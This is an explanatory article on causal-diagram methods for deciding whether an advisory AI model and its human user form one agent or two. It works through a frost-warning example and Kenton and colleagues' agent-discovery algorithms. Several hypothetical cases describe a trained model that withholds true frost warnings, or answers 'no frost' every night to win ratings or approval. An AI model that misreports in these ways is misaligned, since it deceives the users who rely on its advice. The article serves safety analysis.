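# Merging or splitting the human and the model in causal diagrams of advisory AI

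## How does a causal diagram show who is making decisions?

In a causal diagram of a system, each node stands for something that can vary, and each arrow shows that one thing directly influences another. People use these diagrams to work out what would happen if somebody changed part of the system. AI safety researchers also use them to mark which nodes are decisions and which are the goals of those decisions.

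Advisory AI makes it difficult to tell which nodes to mark as decisions. A language model (the model) answers a question and takes no other action, and a person (the user) reads the answer and acts on it. The user makes a decision, but the model's answer may or may not be one as well. Someone who cares only about results could treat the pair as a single decision-maker. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) proposes a causal test for such questions. The test requires a starting diagram, and the label it gives a node depends partly on which other nodes the diagram contains.

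### A night of frost

A grower, who is the user, has a crop in an open field. The node S represents whether there is frost that night, which has probability 0.3. In the evening the user asks the model whether frost is coming. The model's answer, A, is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is frost. The user then covers the crop or leaves it uncovered, which is the action H. Covering costs 1, and frost on an uncovered crop costs 10. The outcome, U, is the negative of the night's cost.

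The coming frost influences the answer (S → A), the answer influences the action (A → H), and the frost and the action together determine the outcome (S → U and H → U). No arrow goes from S to H, because the user learns about the frost only through the answer.

With two possible answers and two possible actions, the user has four rules to choose from.

| User's rule | Chance of covering | Chance of frost on an uncovered crop | Average cost |
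|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the answer | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.34 + 0.30 = 0.64 |
| Always cover | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Never cover | 0 | 0.30 | 3 |
| Do the opposite of the answer | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.66 + 2.70 = 3.36 |

The 0.34 in the top row is the sum of the frosts that the model predicts correctly (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27) and its false alarms (0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07). Following the model's answer is the best rule, and the advice saves this user 0.36 a night compared with covering every time.

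Covering is worthwhile whenever the chance of frost is above one in ten. That chance is 0.27/0.34, or about 79%, after the answer "frost", and 0.03/0.66, or about 4.5%, after "no frost". It therefore makes sense to cover after "frost" and not after "no frost".

### Chance, decision and utility nodes

In an ordinary causal diagram, each node has a rule that determines its value, or the probabilities of its possible values, from the values of its direct causes. An intervention replaces that rule from outside. In a forum introduction to causal models, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues use interventions on a lawn sprinkler and the grass to explain what an arrow means. The arrow runs from the sprinkler to the grass because turning on the sprinkler today changes how green the grass is tomorrow, while making the grass green tomorrow doesn't affect the sprinkler today.

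*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sets out a framework of causal games with three types of node. A chance node, such as the weather, has its rule from the start. A decision node has no rule until the decision-maker chooses one, and the arrows into it show what the decision-maker can see when choosing. A utility node holds a number that a decision-maker wants to be large. A decision-maker with several utility nodes tries to maximise the expected value of their sum. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a summary for general readers, gives the usual drawing conventions: squares for decisions, diamonds for utilities, and dashed arrows for what the decision-maker knows. In diagrams with more than one agent, colours show which decisions and utilities belong to the same agent.

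Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often draw a square around H and a diamond around U without much justification, and that a wrong label then spoils any safety analysis based on the diagram. They wanted labels that an experiment could in principle check.

One definition of an agent starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent's behaviour. A firm sets a price because of the profit it expects, and it would set a different one if it knew customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. An agent is therefore defined as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Because the definition concerns what the system would do under changed conditions, watching it behave well under present conditions can't establish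 that it is an agent.

### Changing a value and changing a mechanism

To put the definition into a diagram, Kenton and colleagues give every node a companion node for its mechanism, the rule by which its value depends on its direct causes. Hammond and colleagues write M_V for the mechanism of a node V, so the frost example has M_S (how common frost is), M_A (how the answer depends on the weather), M_H (the user's rule for covering) and M_U (the losses from covering and from frost). Each mechanism has an arrow to its own node. Mechanisms can also have arrows to one another, and these arrows may form loops, as when two players each adjust to the other, but arrows between ordinary nodes may not. The whole diagram is called a mechanised causal graph.

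An experimenter can now change two things. The first is a value, as when someone tampers with the user's phone one evening so that it shows "frost". The user covers the crop, as on any evening with that answer, and follows the same rule the next day. The second is M_A, as when the developer announces that a new version of the model is right only half the time. Following the model would now cost 2 a night on average, against 1 for always covering, so the user has good reason to ignore it and cover every night. M_H therefore changes in response to M_A.

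Game theorists call an intervention pre-policy if the agents know about it in time to adapt their policies, and post-policy if it comes after the policies are settled and the agents cannot adapt. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues represent a pre-policy intervention as an intervention on a mechanism node and a post-policy intervention as one on an ordinary node. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to interventions that only some of the agents can see. This matters for advice because a user may learn that the price of covers has gone up when nobody has told the model.

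A system that learns by trial and error "knows about" a change once it has experienced it for a while. Kenton and colleagues describe a mouse that runs through the same small maze repeatedly and adjusts its behaviour between runs. A change that holds over all the runs is a change of mechanism, because the mouse can learn from it, while a change in one run after the learning has settled is a change of value. Measuring a mechanism also takes many runs, and strictly speaking infinitely many.

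Some readers have questioned the division between values and mechanisms. In a reply to *Discovering Agents*, a forum post about the paper by zac_kenton (2022), Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Another reader of the post objected that people can change their policy after a single event. One ruined crop, for example, may be enough to end a user's trust in the model. Showing this would require an arrow from a value to a mechanism, but the pseudocode for the published procedure stops with an error if it finds such an arrow.

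Tom Everitt, one of the paper's co-authors, answered Carey by pointing to an appendix on repeated choices. In its example, a program picks one arm of a slot machine, receives a reward, and picks again. In a diagram of two rounds, the program's rule for choosing in the second depends on the arm and reward from the first. If the modeller leaves out that arm and reward and treats the rule as the same variable in both rounds, an arrow remains from the reward mechanism to the rule, so learning from single events now appears as adaptation to a mechanism. This covers users who learn from experience, as long as they have finished learning before anyone measures them. It doesn't cover a user whose trust still changes from night to night, because that user has no settled M_H to measure.

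### Algorithm 1: who responds to what

Kenton and colleagues explain their procedure on a small version of the mouse's maze. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). Because the floor is icy, it ends up on the side it chose only with probability p = 0.75. Its final position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The outcome U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not. Going right succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30, so a mouse that knows these probabilities goes right.

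Algorithm 1 rests on a standard idea of direct causation. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) defines one variable as a direct cause of another, relative to a set of variables, if changing the first still affects the second when every other variable stays fixed. To test this, the experimenter holds all the other variables at some setting, varies the first, and looks for a change in the second. If any setting reveals a change, the experimenter draws an arrow from the first to the second. The experimenter repeats this test for every ordered pair of variables, including mechanisms.

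For the mouse, the most informative experiments change the mechanisms. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that q falls from 0.9 to 0.1, leaves the ice alone, and lets the mouse find out, going right succeeds only 30% of the time and the mouse switches to the left. This gives an arrow from M_U to M_D. If the experimenter then puts the cheese back and changes the ice so that p falls to 0.25, the mouse usually slides the wrong way and should again switch. This gives an arrow from M_X to M_D. Changing the mouse's rule doesn't alter the ice or the placing of the cheese, so no arrows run the other way.

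The experimenter holds the other mechanisms fixed so that each arrow shows a direct effect. Suppose the user's rule responds to a change in frost only because the model's accuracy changes too. With the accuracy held fixed, the rule would not respond, and the experimenter would draw no direct arrow.

Asked how much computation the procedure takes, zac_kenton estimated that its running time grows with the square of the number of variables. That is about right for the number of pairs, but the published procedure also goes through the possible settings of all the other variables, and the number of settings grows much faster. Large diagrams would therefore require shortcuts or thought experiments. The paper explicitly allows thought experiments, and they are easy enough with four nodes.

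### Terminal edges

Carey and colleagues' tutorial gives a rough version of the test that stops at this point. As a rule of thumb, a node is a decision if its mechanism has an arrow coming in, and a utility if its mechanism has an arrow going out. In the mouse example, this rule identifies the decision correctly, but M_X has an arrow going out, so the rule also counts the mouse's position, X, as a utility. This is wrong because the mouse goes to the right-hand square for the cheese and doesn't value being there in itself.

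Kenton and colleagues separate the two by cutting nodes off from their effects. To cut off a node, the experimenter changes the mechanisms of its children (the nodes its arrows lead to) so that they ignore everything that normally influences them. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is then a terminal edge if it passes two checks:

1. The mechanism of V still responds to the mechanism of W after the experimenter has cut W off from its children. At least one way of making the cut must leave a response.
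2. The mechanism of V stops responding once the experimenter has cut V off from its children. It must stop under every way of making the cut.

The check on W identifies variables that matter for their own sake. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, so the arrow from M_X to M_D is not terminal. The outcome U has no children to cut off, so the arrow from M_U to M_D is terminal.

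The check on V tests whether the adaptation is for the sake of anything V brings about. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, moving the cheese gives it no reason to choose differently, so the arrow from M_U to M_D passes this check too. Many mechanisms respond to others without passing it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system that scores its suggestions by the clicks it predicts from records of past users. If people began to react differently to what they see, the prediction rule would change as well, so an arrow runs from the mechanism of people's reactions to the mechanism of the score. But the score has no children in that diagram, so there is nothing to cut and the response remains. The arrow is therefore not terminal, and the score does not count as a decision even though it tracks a change in people.

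### Algorithm 2: from edges to agents

Algorithm 2 uses the terminal edges to label each node. A node is a decision if a terminal edge ends at its mechanism, a utility if a terminal edge starts at its mechanism, and a chance node otherwise. In the mouse example, the only terminal edge goes from M_U to M_D, so D is a decision, U is a utility, and the position X is a chance node.

The terminal edges determine how many agents there are. Nodes that these edges link, directly or through a chain and regardless of direction, form a group, and each group gets its own colour and counts as one agent. Two decisions that adapt to the same utility therefore belong to one agent, while two decisions with separate utilities belong to different agents. A system whose mechanisms never respond to one another has no terminal edges and no agents, and its diagram is an ordinary causal diagram. The agency verdict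 for a diagram is the set of nodes that are decisions and the number of agents they belong to.

### What the correctness theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms, run one after the other, recover the true diagram, with every decision, utility and colour right. The proof needs five assumptions. In plain words:

- Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, and directed paths from decisions to utilities tie its nodes into one group that shares no member with another agent's group.
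- Whatever mechanism the experimenter changes, every agent finds out and responds with the best available policy in every situation it could face.
- An agent that is indifferent between several best policies always picks the same one, by a fixed order of preference, so it never switches without a reason.
- Only decisions have terminal edges coming into their mechanisms.
- The experimenter can give any node any deterministic rule, including a rule that ignores the node's causes.

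Of its assumptions, the paper singles out the grouping assumption as excluding cases a modeller might care about, and it gives two examples. In an assistance game, a human and a robot share one utility, and the robot must infer the human's preferences from the human's behaviour. The modeller intends two agents, but Algorithm 2 groups all the decisions linked through the shared utility and returns one agent. In the second example, a first agent's choice affects a second agent's utility but has no directed path to the first agent's own utility. The second agent's choice affects both utilities, and its policy responds to the first agent's policy. The first agent could therefore benefit by committing to a policy that the second would respond to, yet Algorithm 2 labels the first agent's decision and utility as chance variables.

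The assumption about best responses seems at least as demanding for human users. If a grower keeps following the model out of habit, long after the price of covers has made that foolish, the grower shows no response to the price, and the experimenter draws no arrow. The assumption that only decisions receive terminal edges comes close to assuming what the experimenter wants to find out, because it guarantees that only a real decision can pass both checks. The theorem therefore applies to a system that is already a game of the right kind, and it doesn't establish whether a given real system is one.

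Kenton and colleagues also give a weaker guarantee under weaker assumptions. Algorithm 2 will identify any decision if the diagram includes the decision's utility or a node between the two, that node matters enough to shape the agent's behaviour, and the agent can respond to some changes of mechanism that alter the best policy. If only these conditions hold, the algorithm may also mislabel other nodes as decisions.

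Lemma 3 in the paper, which relies on the same five assumptions, avoids a good deal of experimenting by relating terminal edges to the arrows between ordinary nodes. For an agent's decision D and one of its utilities U, there is a terminal edge from M_U to M_D exactly when a directed path leads from D to U without passing through another of that agent's utilities. So terminal edges into a decision come only from nodes downstream of it. A node that the decision-maker sees before acting may change the best policy a great deal, but its mechanism never has a terminal edge into that decision.

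### The user's rule under the test

The labels for the frost example come from applying Kenton and colleagues' definitions to its numbers, because they do not work through a case with a language model and its user. The first label is for the user's action, assuming the user responds as well as possible to what is known.

If the price of covering rises from 1 to 9 and nothing else changes, following the answer costs 0.34 × 9 + 0.30 = 3.36 a night and never covering costs 3. The user stops covering, so M_H responds to M_U. If the price stays at 1 but the probability of frost falls to 0.01, nearly all the alarms are false, and following the answer costs 0.118 a night while never covering costs 0.10. The user again stops covering, so M_H also responds to M_S. The announcement that the model is right only half the time showed that M_H responds to M_A as well.

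Of these three arrows, only the one from M_U is terminal. The outcome has no children, so the response to the price survives the check on W. The response also disappears, as it should, if an insurer makes the user's result the same whatever happens and whether or not the user covers. Raising or lowering that fixed amount then gives the user no reason to cover more or less often.

The arrow from M_S fails because cutting frost off from its effects includes making the outcome independent of its causes, and the user then has no reason to care about the frost rate. The arrow from M_A fails because A's only child is the user's own action, so cutting A off hides the answer from the user. The user then covers every night at a cost of 1, however accurate the answer is. Lemma 3 gives the same result without any experiment, since neither S nor A is downstream of H.

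So the user's action is a decision and the outcome is its utility. The answer's label is not yet settled. M_A will receive a terminal edge only if the rule behind the model's answers would have been different had those answers had different effects. That depends on whether the system includes the training that produced the model.

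## What changes when the user and the model are drawn as one node or as two?

Drawing the model's answer and the user's action as one node makes the diagram smaller and reduces the number of experiments needed. This may be enough for someone who only wants to know how often the crop will freeze. But merging the nodes can also change the conclusion about agency, because the merged node has only one mechanism, so an experimenter can no longer check whether the model's rule or the user's rule responds.

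Modellers often have to choose whether to draw something as one node or two. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws several proposals for building safe AI as diagrams with decisions and utilities. One diagram uses a single node for the state of the environment, while another, where the reward function can change, uses two. The paper leaves such choices to the modeller, provided the diagram gets the causal relationships right.

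### Two ways of merging

The simplest way to merge the pair is to drop the answer. The modeller deletes A and draws an arrow from the frost straight to the user's action, which leaves S → H, H → U and S → U. The mechanism M_H now has a different meaning. In the original diagram it was the user's rule for responding to an answer. Without A, it gives the chance of covering on a frosty night and on a frost-free night, and this chance depends on the model as well as the user:

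P(cover | S) = P("frost" | S) × P(cover | "frost") + P("no frost" | S) × P(cover | "no frost")

When covering costs 1 and the user follows the answer, the chances of covering are 0.9 and 0.1.

Kenton and colleagues give an example of the same change of meaning. A designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, and a workshop builds the thermometer. In a diagram with nodes for the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of its readings, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the readings is its utility. If the modeller drops the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. The two verdicts are compatible because dropping the blueprint changes what the thermometer's mechanism describes, from how the workshop follows a blueprint to which thermometers get made. A reader of their forum post wanted to treat one of their two-agent examples similarly, by folding one part of a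 learning program into the mechanism of the other part's action.

The other way of merging keeps the answer and combines it with the action in a single node, J. This node has four possible values, one for each combination of answer and action, with arrows S → J and J → U. Its mechanism M_J gives the chance of each combination on frosty and frost-free nights. While covering costs 1, the only combinations that occur are "frost" with a covered crop and "no frost" with an uncovered one.

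Merging nodes also requires defining what it means to observe the merged node and to intervene on it. When Kenton and colleagues merge the mechanisms of two rounds of a slot-machine game, they define observing the merged mechanism as observing the second round's mechanism, and intervening on it as setting the mechanisms of both rounds. Intervening on J's mechanism means setting the model's rule and the user's rule together.

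A modeller who drops the answer can no longer represent what happens if somebody tampers with it. *Do Not Marginalize Mechanisms, Rather Consolidate!* (2023) describes a compromise in which the modeller chooses which interventions to keep and combines everything else into one equation. In its example, a program plays a simple platform game, and a large diagram connects the state of the game to the program's moves. In the short combined equation, the program collects the coin unless someone forbids it, then heads straight for the flag. The equation also shows that the program is greedy, since its moves don't take into account the higher total reward from the power-up and the enemy together. A modeller could combine the frost example in the same way and still keep tampering with the user's phone as the one intervention.

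The answer can be dropped here because it influences only one other node. But if two growers read the same answer, they would both cover on 90% of frosty nights, whereas two growers acting independently would both cover on only 81%. A diagram without the answer can't explain the difference. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* describes a similar problem in its diagram of reward modelling, where removing one node would leave the correlation between pieces of feedback data unexplained.

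### When covering costs 8

Suppose the price of covering rises from 1 to 8 and everything else stays the same. Following the answer now costs 0.34 × 8 + 0.30 = 3.02 a night, and never covering costs 3. The difference is small, but a user who always responds as well as possible stops covering.

The same thing could happen to the crop if the user and the model divided the work very differently. Suppose the user is a farm worker who always follows instructions to cover the crop whenever the model answers "frost", and the developer retrains the model on each night's losses. The model's weather data is right 90% of the time. If covering costs 1, the model does best to report what the data show. If covering costs 8, it does best to answer "no frost" every night, because the worker then never covers.

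| | Price 1, either system | Price 8, only the user adapts | Price 8, only the model adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the answer "frost", given frost / no frost | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0 / 0 |
| Chance of covering after "frost" / "no frost" | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Chance of covering, given frost / no frost | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

A modeller who has dropped the answer sees only the bottom row. In both systems, the merged mechanism changes when the price changes. This response passes both checks, as the user's response did in the two-node diagram. The merged node is therefore a decision, the outcome is its utility, and there is one agent.

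The upper rows distinguish the two systems. When only the user adapts, M_H responds to the price and M_A does not, so the action is a decision and the answer is a chance node. When only the model adapts, the labels are reversed. A safety analyst would want to know which system is in use, since in the second a trained model has begun to withhold frost warnings because of what they lead the worker to do.

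Merging into J preserves more of the evidence. At a price of 8, "frost" with an uncovered crop occurs on 34% of nights if only the user adapts and never if only the model does, so someone who examined M_J closely could work out which part had changed. But Algorithm 2 gives both systems the same agency verdict, because it uses only the fact that M_J responded.

The merged node also makes poor decisions given the information it appears to have. The arrow from S suggests that it sees the frost before it acts. Anyone who did would cover only on frosty nights and lose an average of 0.3 × 8 = 2.40, but the pair never covers and loses 3. This doesn't affect the label, because both checks test only whether a mechanism responds, not how well. But the merged diagram violates the best-response assumption behind Kenton and colleagues' correctness theorem, so the theorem no longer guarantees the verdict.

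### Five systems and their verdicts

The verdicts in the table come from applying Kenton and colleagues' two algorithms to five versions of the frost example, assuming that each party adapts, or fails to adapt, as described. In the first four versions, both ways of merging give the same verdict. The fifth version has an extra node for the rating that the developer trains the model to increase. The answer influences both that rating and the action, so the verdict for this version is for the joint node J.

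| System | Answer and action as two nodes | Answer and action as one node |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, user who adapts | Action is a decision, answer is a chance node; one agent | One decision; one agent |
| Model trained on the outcome, user with a fixed protocol | Answer is a decision, action is a chance node; one agent | One decision; one agent |
| Both adapt to the same outcome | Both are decisions with one shared utility; one agent | One decision; one agent |
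| Neither adapts | No decisions; no agents | No decisions; no agents |
| Model trained on ratings, user who wants low losses | Both are decisions with separate utilities; two agents | One decision with two utilities; one agent |

Three different systems have the same entry in the right-hand column. A finding that "the user and the model together are an agent" therefore leaves open whether the user adapts, the model adapts, or both do.

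A published result supports the verdict when neither party adapts. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) studies when several parts of a system can count as one agent. It proves that a merged node is not a "non-trivial" agent if the mechanisms inside it stay the same however the mechanisms outside it change. The word "non-trivial" is needed because any node can pass for an agent whose goal values every outcome equally, since everything it does is then equally good. A non-trivial agent must behave differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

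The proof assumes that the smaller diagram faithfully represents the larger one, and that merging hasn't combined different values of the node's causes. The frost example shows why the second condition is necessary. Suppose S records only "frost" and the model detects hard frosts more reliably than light ones. In a year with mostly light frosts, the chance of covering on a frosty night would fall, and an experimenter could mistake this for adaptation even though neither the user nor the model had changed its rule.

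### One agent with two goals

In the system with ratings, a panel reads the model's answers each evening and gives five stars to "no frost", because it is pleasant to hear, and three to "frost". The developer trains the model only on these ratings, so it answers "no frost" every night. The answer therefore carries no information, and the user covers the crop every night at a cost of 1 because leaving it uncovered would cost 3.

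In the two-node diagram, the terminal edges form two separate groups, so Algorithm 2 finds two agents. If the panel came to prefer warnings, the model would change its answers, so there is an edge from the mechanism of the rating to M_A. If the price of covering rose to 4, the user would stop covering, so there is an edge from M_U to M_H. Raising the price would not change the model's answers, because the price does not affect the ratings.

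The merged node responds to both changes. When the panel's taste changes, the usual combination goes from "no frost" with a covered crop to "frost" with a covered crop. When the price rises to 4, the usual combination becomes "no frost" with an uncovered crop. Both responses pass the two checks, so the merged node counts as a single agent that wants high ratings and low losses.

That description leads to a false prediction. A single decision-maker with both goals and the model's weather data would still answer "no frost" to please the panel, but would cover the crop only when the data pointed to frost. It would collect all the stars and lose 0.64 a night. The actual pair loses 1, because the model has the weather data, the user controls the covers, and nothing in the model's training rewards passing the data on. The merged diagram hides the answer inside one node, which removes the communication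 gap that causes the loss.

### Two nodes that still count as one agent

A diagram can have separate nodes for the model's answer and the user's action and still contain only one agent. When both decisions adapt to the same outcome, terminal edges run from M_U to M_A and from M_U to M_H, so Algorithm 2 gives them the same colour, which marks them as belonging to one agent.

Kenton and colleagues treat merging the human and the robot into one agent as a failure. Their example is the assistance game, which is close to advisory AI. The human and the robot each make two decisions in it. Kenton and colleagues believe Algorithm 1 produces the correct mechanised causal graph, but the grouping step that follows wrongly assigns all four decisions to one agent.

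They suggest that a later version of the grouping step might use sufficient recall, a condition from game theory. A diagram has sufficient recall if, for each agent, the arrows between the mechanisms of that agent's decisions never form a loop. In the frost example, the condition would separate the user from the model. If the user began to cover after "no frost" instead of after "frost", a model trained on the outcome would reverse its answers. If the model reversed its answers, the user would reverse the rule for covering. The arrows run both ways between M_A and M_H, so the two decisions can't belong to one agent with sufficient recall.

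The loop exists because the user doesn't have the information the model had. A grower who studied the weather data in the afternoon, wrote "frost" on a note, and still remembered the data in the evening wouldn't need the note. The grower's rule for covering would depend on the data, so the note's convention wouldn't matter.

A grower who forgot the data would need the note, and game theorists often treat a team as a single player who forgets. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) introduces its running example with two teammates, Alice and Bob, who each choose a side of a coin without consulting the other and win or lose together. It counts them as one player because they share a goal. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) represents each team as one agent with imperfect recall. It also discusses the reverse case, a single agent spread over several places that must act in one place before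 learning what happened in another. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) applies the idea to diagrams with several decision-makers and notes that imperfect recall commonly arises in teams whose members share a goal but can't communicate perfectly.

So it isn't absurd to count a user and a model as one agent when they adapt to the same outcome. The arrows are the same for a grower advised by a model and for a forgetful grower who works alone and leaves a one-word note for the evening. The proposed repair would therefore have the drawback of counting the forgetful grower as two agents. To tell the two cases apart, a modeller needs information that the diagram doesn't contain, such as where one body or computer ends and another begins.

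Two decisions with a shared utility can also have a stable result that one merged decision would never produce. Jørgensen and colleagues consider two agents who each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. If each makes the best response to the other, both choosing 1 is stable, and so is both choosing 0, because either agent would lose by switching alone. A merged node that picks both numbers at once always picks 1 and 1. The merged diagram therefore rules out a result that can occur, and Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that it doesn't represent the pair correctly. The merged diagram is correct if each agent assumes that the other will adjust to its choice, because both then choose 1.

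The user and the model can get stuck in a similar way. Suppose the user ignores the model's answers and covers every night. The answers then have no effect on the outcome, so training on the outcome does not reward accuracy. If the answers carry no information, the user is right to ignore them. The pair loses 1 a night when it could lose 0.64, and neither can improve the result by changing alone. A merged node that chose both the answers and when to cover would switch directly to the arrangement that loses 0.64.

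The causal test does not detect this, because it changes one mechanism at a time and holds the others fixed. The model's rule responds to the price when the user's rule is held at "follow the answer", and the user's rule also responds to it when the model is held at 90% accuracy. Algorithm 2 returns one agent for the shared outcome, even if the actual user and model have settled into the worse arrangement.

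### How merging can erase an agent

Every merged diagram so far is judged to contain at least one agent if the two-node diagram contains one. This is no longer true when the modeller also puts the model's goal inside the merged node.

Suppose the user taps a button to approve or disapprove of each answer, and the developer trains the model on these ratings. The user approves of "no frost" more often than "frost", and follows a fixed protocol of covering the crop only when the answer is "frost". The model learns to answer "no frost" every night, so the user never covers the crop. The average loss is 3, compared with 0.64 if the answers had been as accurate as the data allow.

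When approval is a separate node, the test can detect that training adapts the model's answers to what the user approves of. If the user began to approve of warnings, training would produce different answers. This change in approval would not affect the answers if they no longer influenced anything. The mechanism of approval has a terminal edge to M_A, the mechanism of the answer, so the answer is a decision and approval is its utility.

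A modeller might now draw a single node for "the user and the model together". Because the user taps the button, this node would naturally include the approval along with the answer and the action. Its only child is the outcome, U, and its mechanism doesn't respond to changes in the price of covering, since neither the model's training nor the user's protocol depends on that price. Algorithm 2 finds no decisions or agents. The change in what the user approves of is now a change in the merged mechanism itself, so the experimenter can no longer vary the approval rule from outside and watch the answers respond.

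If the user does adapt to the price, the merged node remains a decision, but its only utility is the outcome. The analysis then finds a single agent whose goal is to limit the losses. The diagram no longer shows the model's pursuit of approval, even though that is why the answers are useless and the user has to cover every night.

Leaving a goal out of the diagram causes a smaller error than merging it with the decision, because Algorithm 2 can still identify the decision from a node between the decision and the goal. In the thermometer example, a modeller who leaves out the correctness of the readings still finds that the blueprint is a decision, but the thermometer is now labelled as its utility. The same would happen if the answer affected how reassured the user felt, and the user's approval depended on that feeling. A modeller who left out the approval would still identify the answer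 as a decision, but would mistake reassurance for the final goal.

A modeller who merges the answer and the approval into one node also has to put the feeling of reassurance inside it, along with anything else on the way from the answer to the approval. If the feeling stayed outside, one arrow would lead from the merged node to the feeling and another would lead back, and arrows between ordinary nodes can't form a loop.

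In the comments on Kenton and colleagues' forum post, Kenton, one of the method's inventors, suggested that people could merge variables when an experiment would otherwise take too much computation. He had no results, but he expected that merging would not change whether a diagram contains any agents, although it might change the number of agents and the labels of the nodes. Merging the answer, the approval and the action is a counterexample, because it takes the count from one agent to none. The paper makes the more cautious claim that the choice of how coarsely to draw a system may affect whether agents are discovered.

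### Rules for reading a merged verdict

A merged node is a decision if the user or the model adapts to something downstream of the whole node, given how the other actually behaves. If the diagram leaves out the model's answer, that adaptation must also change the user's action. For example, the model might change its answers completely when the price of covering changes, but if the user ignores them, the merged node's mechanism stays the same.

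When the user and the model are drawn as one node, testing that node for agency doesn't show which part of it adapts. To support a claim that the model is an agent, the diagram needs a separate node for the model's answer, and the experimenter has to hold the user's rule fixed while testing the model's rule.

The number of agents is less reliable than the labels. Two parties that share a goal count as one agent whether the modeller draws them as one node or two. Merging two parties with separate goals also produces one agent, with several goals. Finding one agent is therefore weak evidence that the user and the model share a goal.

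When the user and the model are merged into one node, a finding of "no agents" is informative only if the quantities that might have shaped the answers, such as ratings, approval or measured accuracy, are outside that node. An experimenter can then change those quantities and see whether the answers change too.

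## When does the model's answer count as a decision?

When the answer has its own node, its label depends on whether the system under test includes the training that produced M_A, the model's rule for answering. A language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns text into answers, are fixed after training, so they don't change when the price of covers does. But training might have produced different weights at another price.

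### The thermostat and its designers

Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermostat. If somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat wouldn't adapt, so by their definition it isn't an agent. Designers who knew about the alteration would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same of most programs that learn by trial and error. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy usually isn't, because it would only change if somebody retrained it. They admit that considering the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

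In the frost example, suppose the farm worker follows the fixed protocol and the model is trained on each night's losses while covering costs 1. If the price then rises to 9, a retrained model would answer "no frost" every night. The frozen model still gives warnings and the worker still covers, so the average loss is 3.36, compared with 3 for the retrained model. If the diagram leaves out the training, M_A doesn't respond to the price and the answer is a chance node. Including the training makes the answer a decision, with the outcome as its utility.

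*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* instead treats a frozen system as an agent. It concedes that the system's utility is "a kind of fiction", but argues that the fiction predicts what the system will do, because the system still acts as if it were optimising its training reward. This works as long as conditions resemble those in training. The assumption that the frozen model minimises losses correctly predicts its answers at a price of 1, but at a price of 9 it wrongly predicts that the model will answer "no frost" every night. Someone who wants to know how a deployed model will behave after a change should therefore test the model directly rather than infer its behaviour from its training. The training matters for explaining why the model answers as it does and for predicting the next version.

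### Changes announced in the prompt

Language models complicate this because the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, can describe new consequences. The model's answers may then change while its weights stay the same. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues borrow a scale from Dennett that sorts agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They place language models on the highest level, partly because people can teach them some things in the prompt. They also suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts by changing mechanisms at different timescales.

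Suppose the developer freezes the model and adds a notice to every prompt. The notice states that the worker covers the crop whenever the answer is "frost", that covering now costs 9, and that the model should keep losses low. A capable model could work out that "no frost" is the best answer every night. Whether this is a change in M_A depends on how the modeller draws the notice.

One option is to draw the notice as an ordinary node with an arrow to the answer. M_A is then the frozen rule that produces an answer from the weather data and the notice. The model reacts to the notice as a thermostat reacts to a drop in temperature, so the answer is a chance node.

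This drawing has a formal problem if the notice reports the true price. The price is part of M_U, so M_U must have an arrow to the notice, which also has its own mechanism. Algorithm 1 allows each ordinary node only one mechanism as a direct cause and stops with an error if it finds two. Jørgensen and colleagues also pair each mechanism with exactly one ordinary node. The modeller could give the price its own node, with arrows to the notice and the outcome, but then a change in price on a given night is a change in that node's value.

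The other option is to treat the notice as part of the model's rule. M_A then describes how the model turns weather data into answers while a particular notice is in place. The arrow from M_U now runs to M_A, which the algorithm accepts, and the answer can count as a decision.

The case for the second drawing is that people are treated the same way. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because humans usually adapt once they are told of a change, and mention natural language as an easy way to tell them. It would be odd to accept a letter to a grower but reject a notice to a model. The test is only whether the rule responds while the change is in force, so a forgetful grower who reads the price off a sign every evening would pass. It therefore doesn't matter that the frozen model, unlike a grower who remembers the letter, goes back to its old answers once the notice is gone.

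A response to the notice isn't enough to make the answer a decision. The experimenter also has to cut the answer off from its effects, for instance by having the worker ignore it and saying so in the notice. If the answers still vary with the stated price, the model is reacting to the wording and not to its answers' effects, and the arrow isn't terminal.

Even a model that passes this check got its goal from the notice. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency more strictly, as behaviour driven by the system's own objective. It argues that deception in pursuit of an objective supplied in the prompt can't establish such agency, because the supplied objective is enough to explain the deception. None of the experimental designs it tested could show that the objective was the model's own. Kenton and colleagues' test doesn't depend on where a goal came from, so "the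 answer is a decision" is a weaker claim than "the model has goals of its own".

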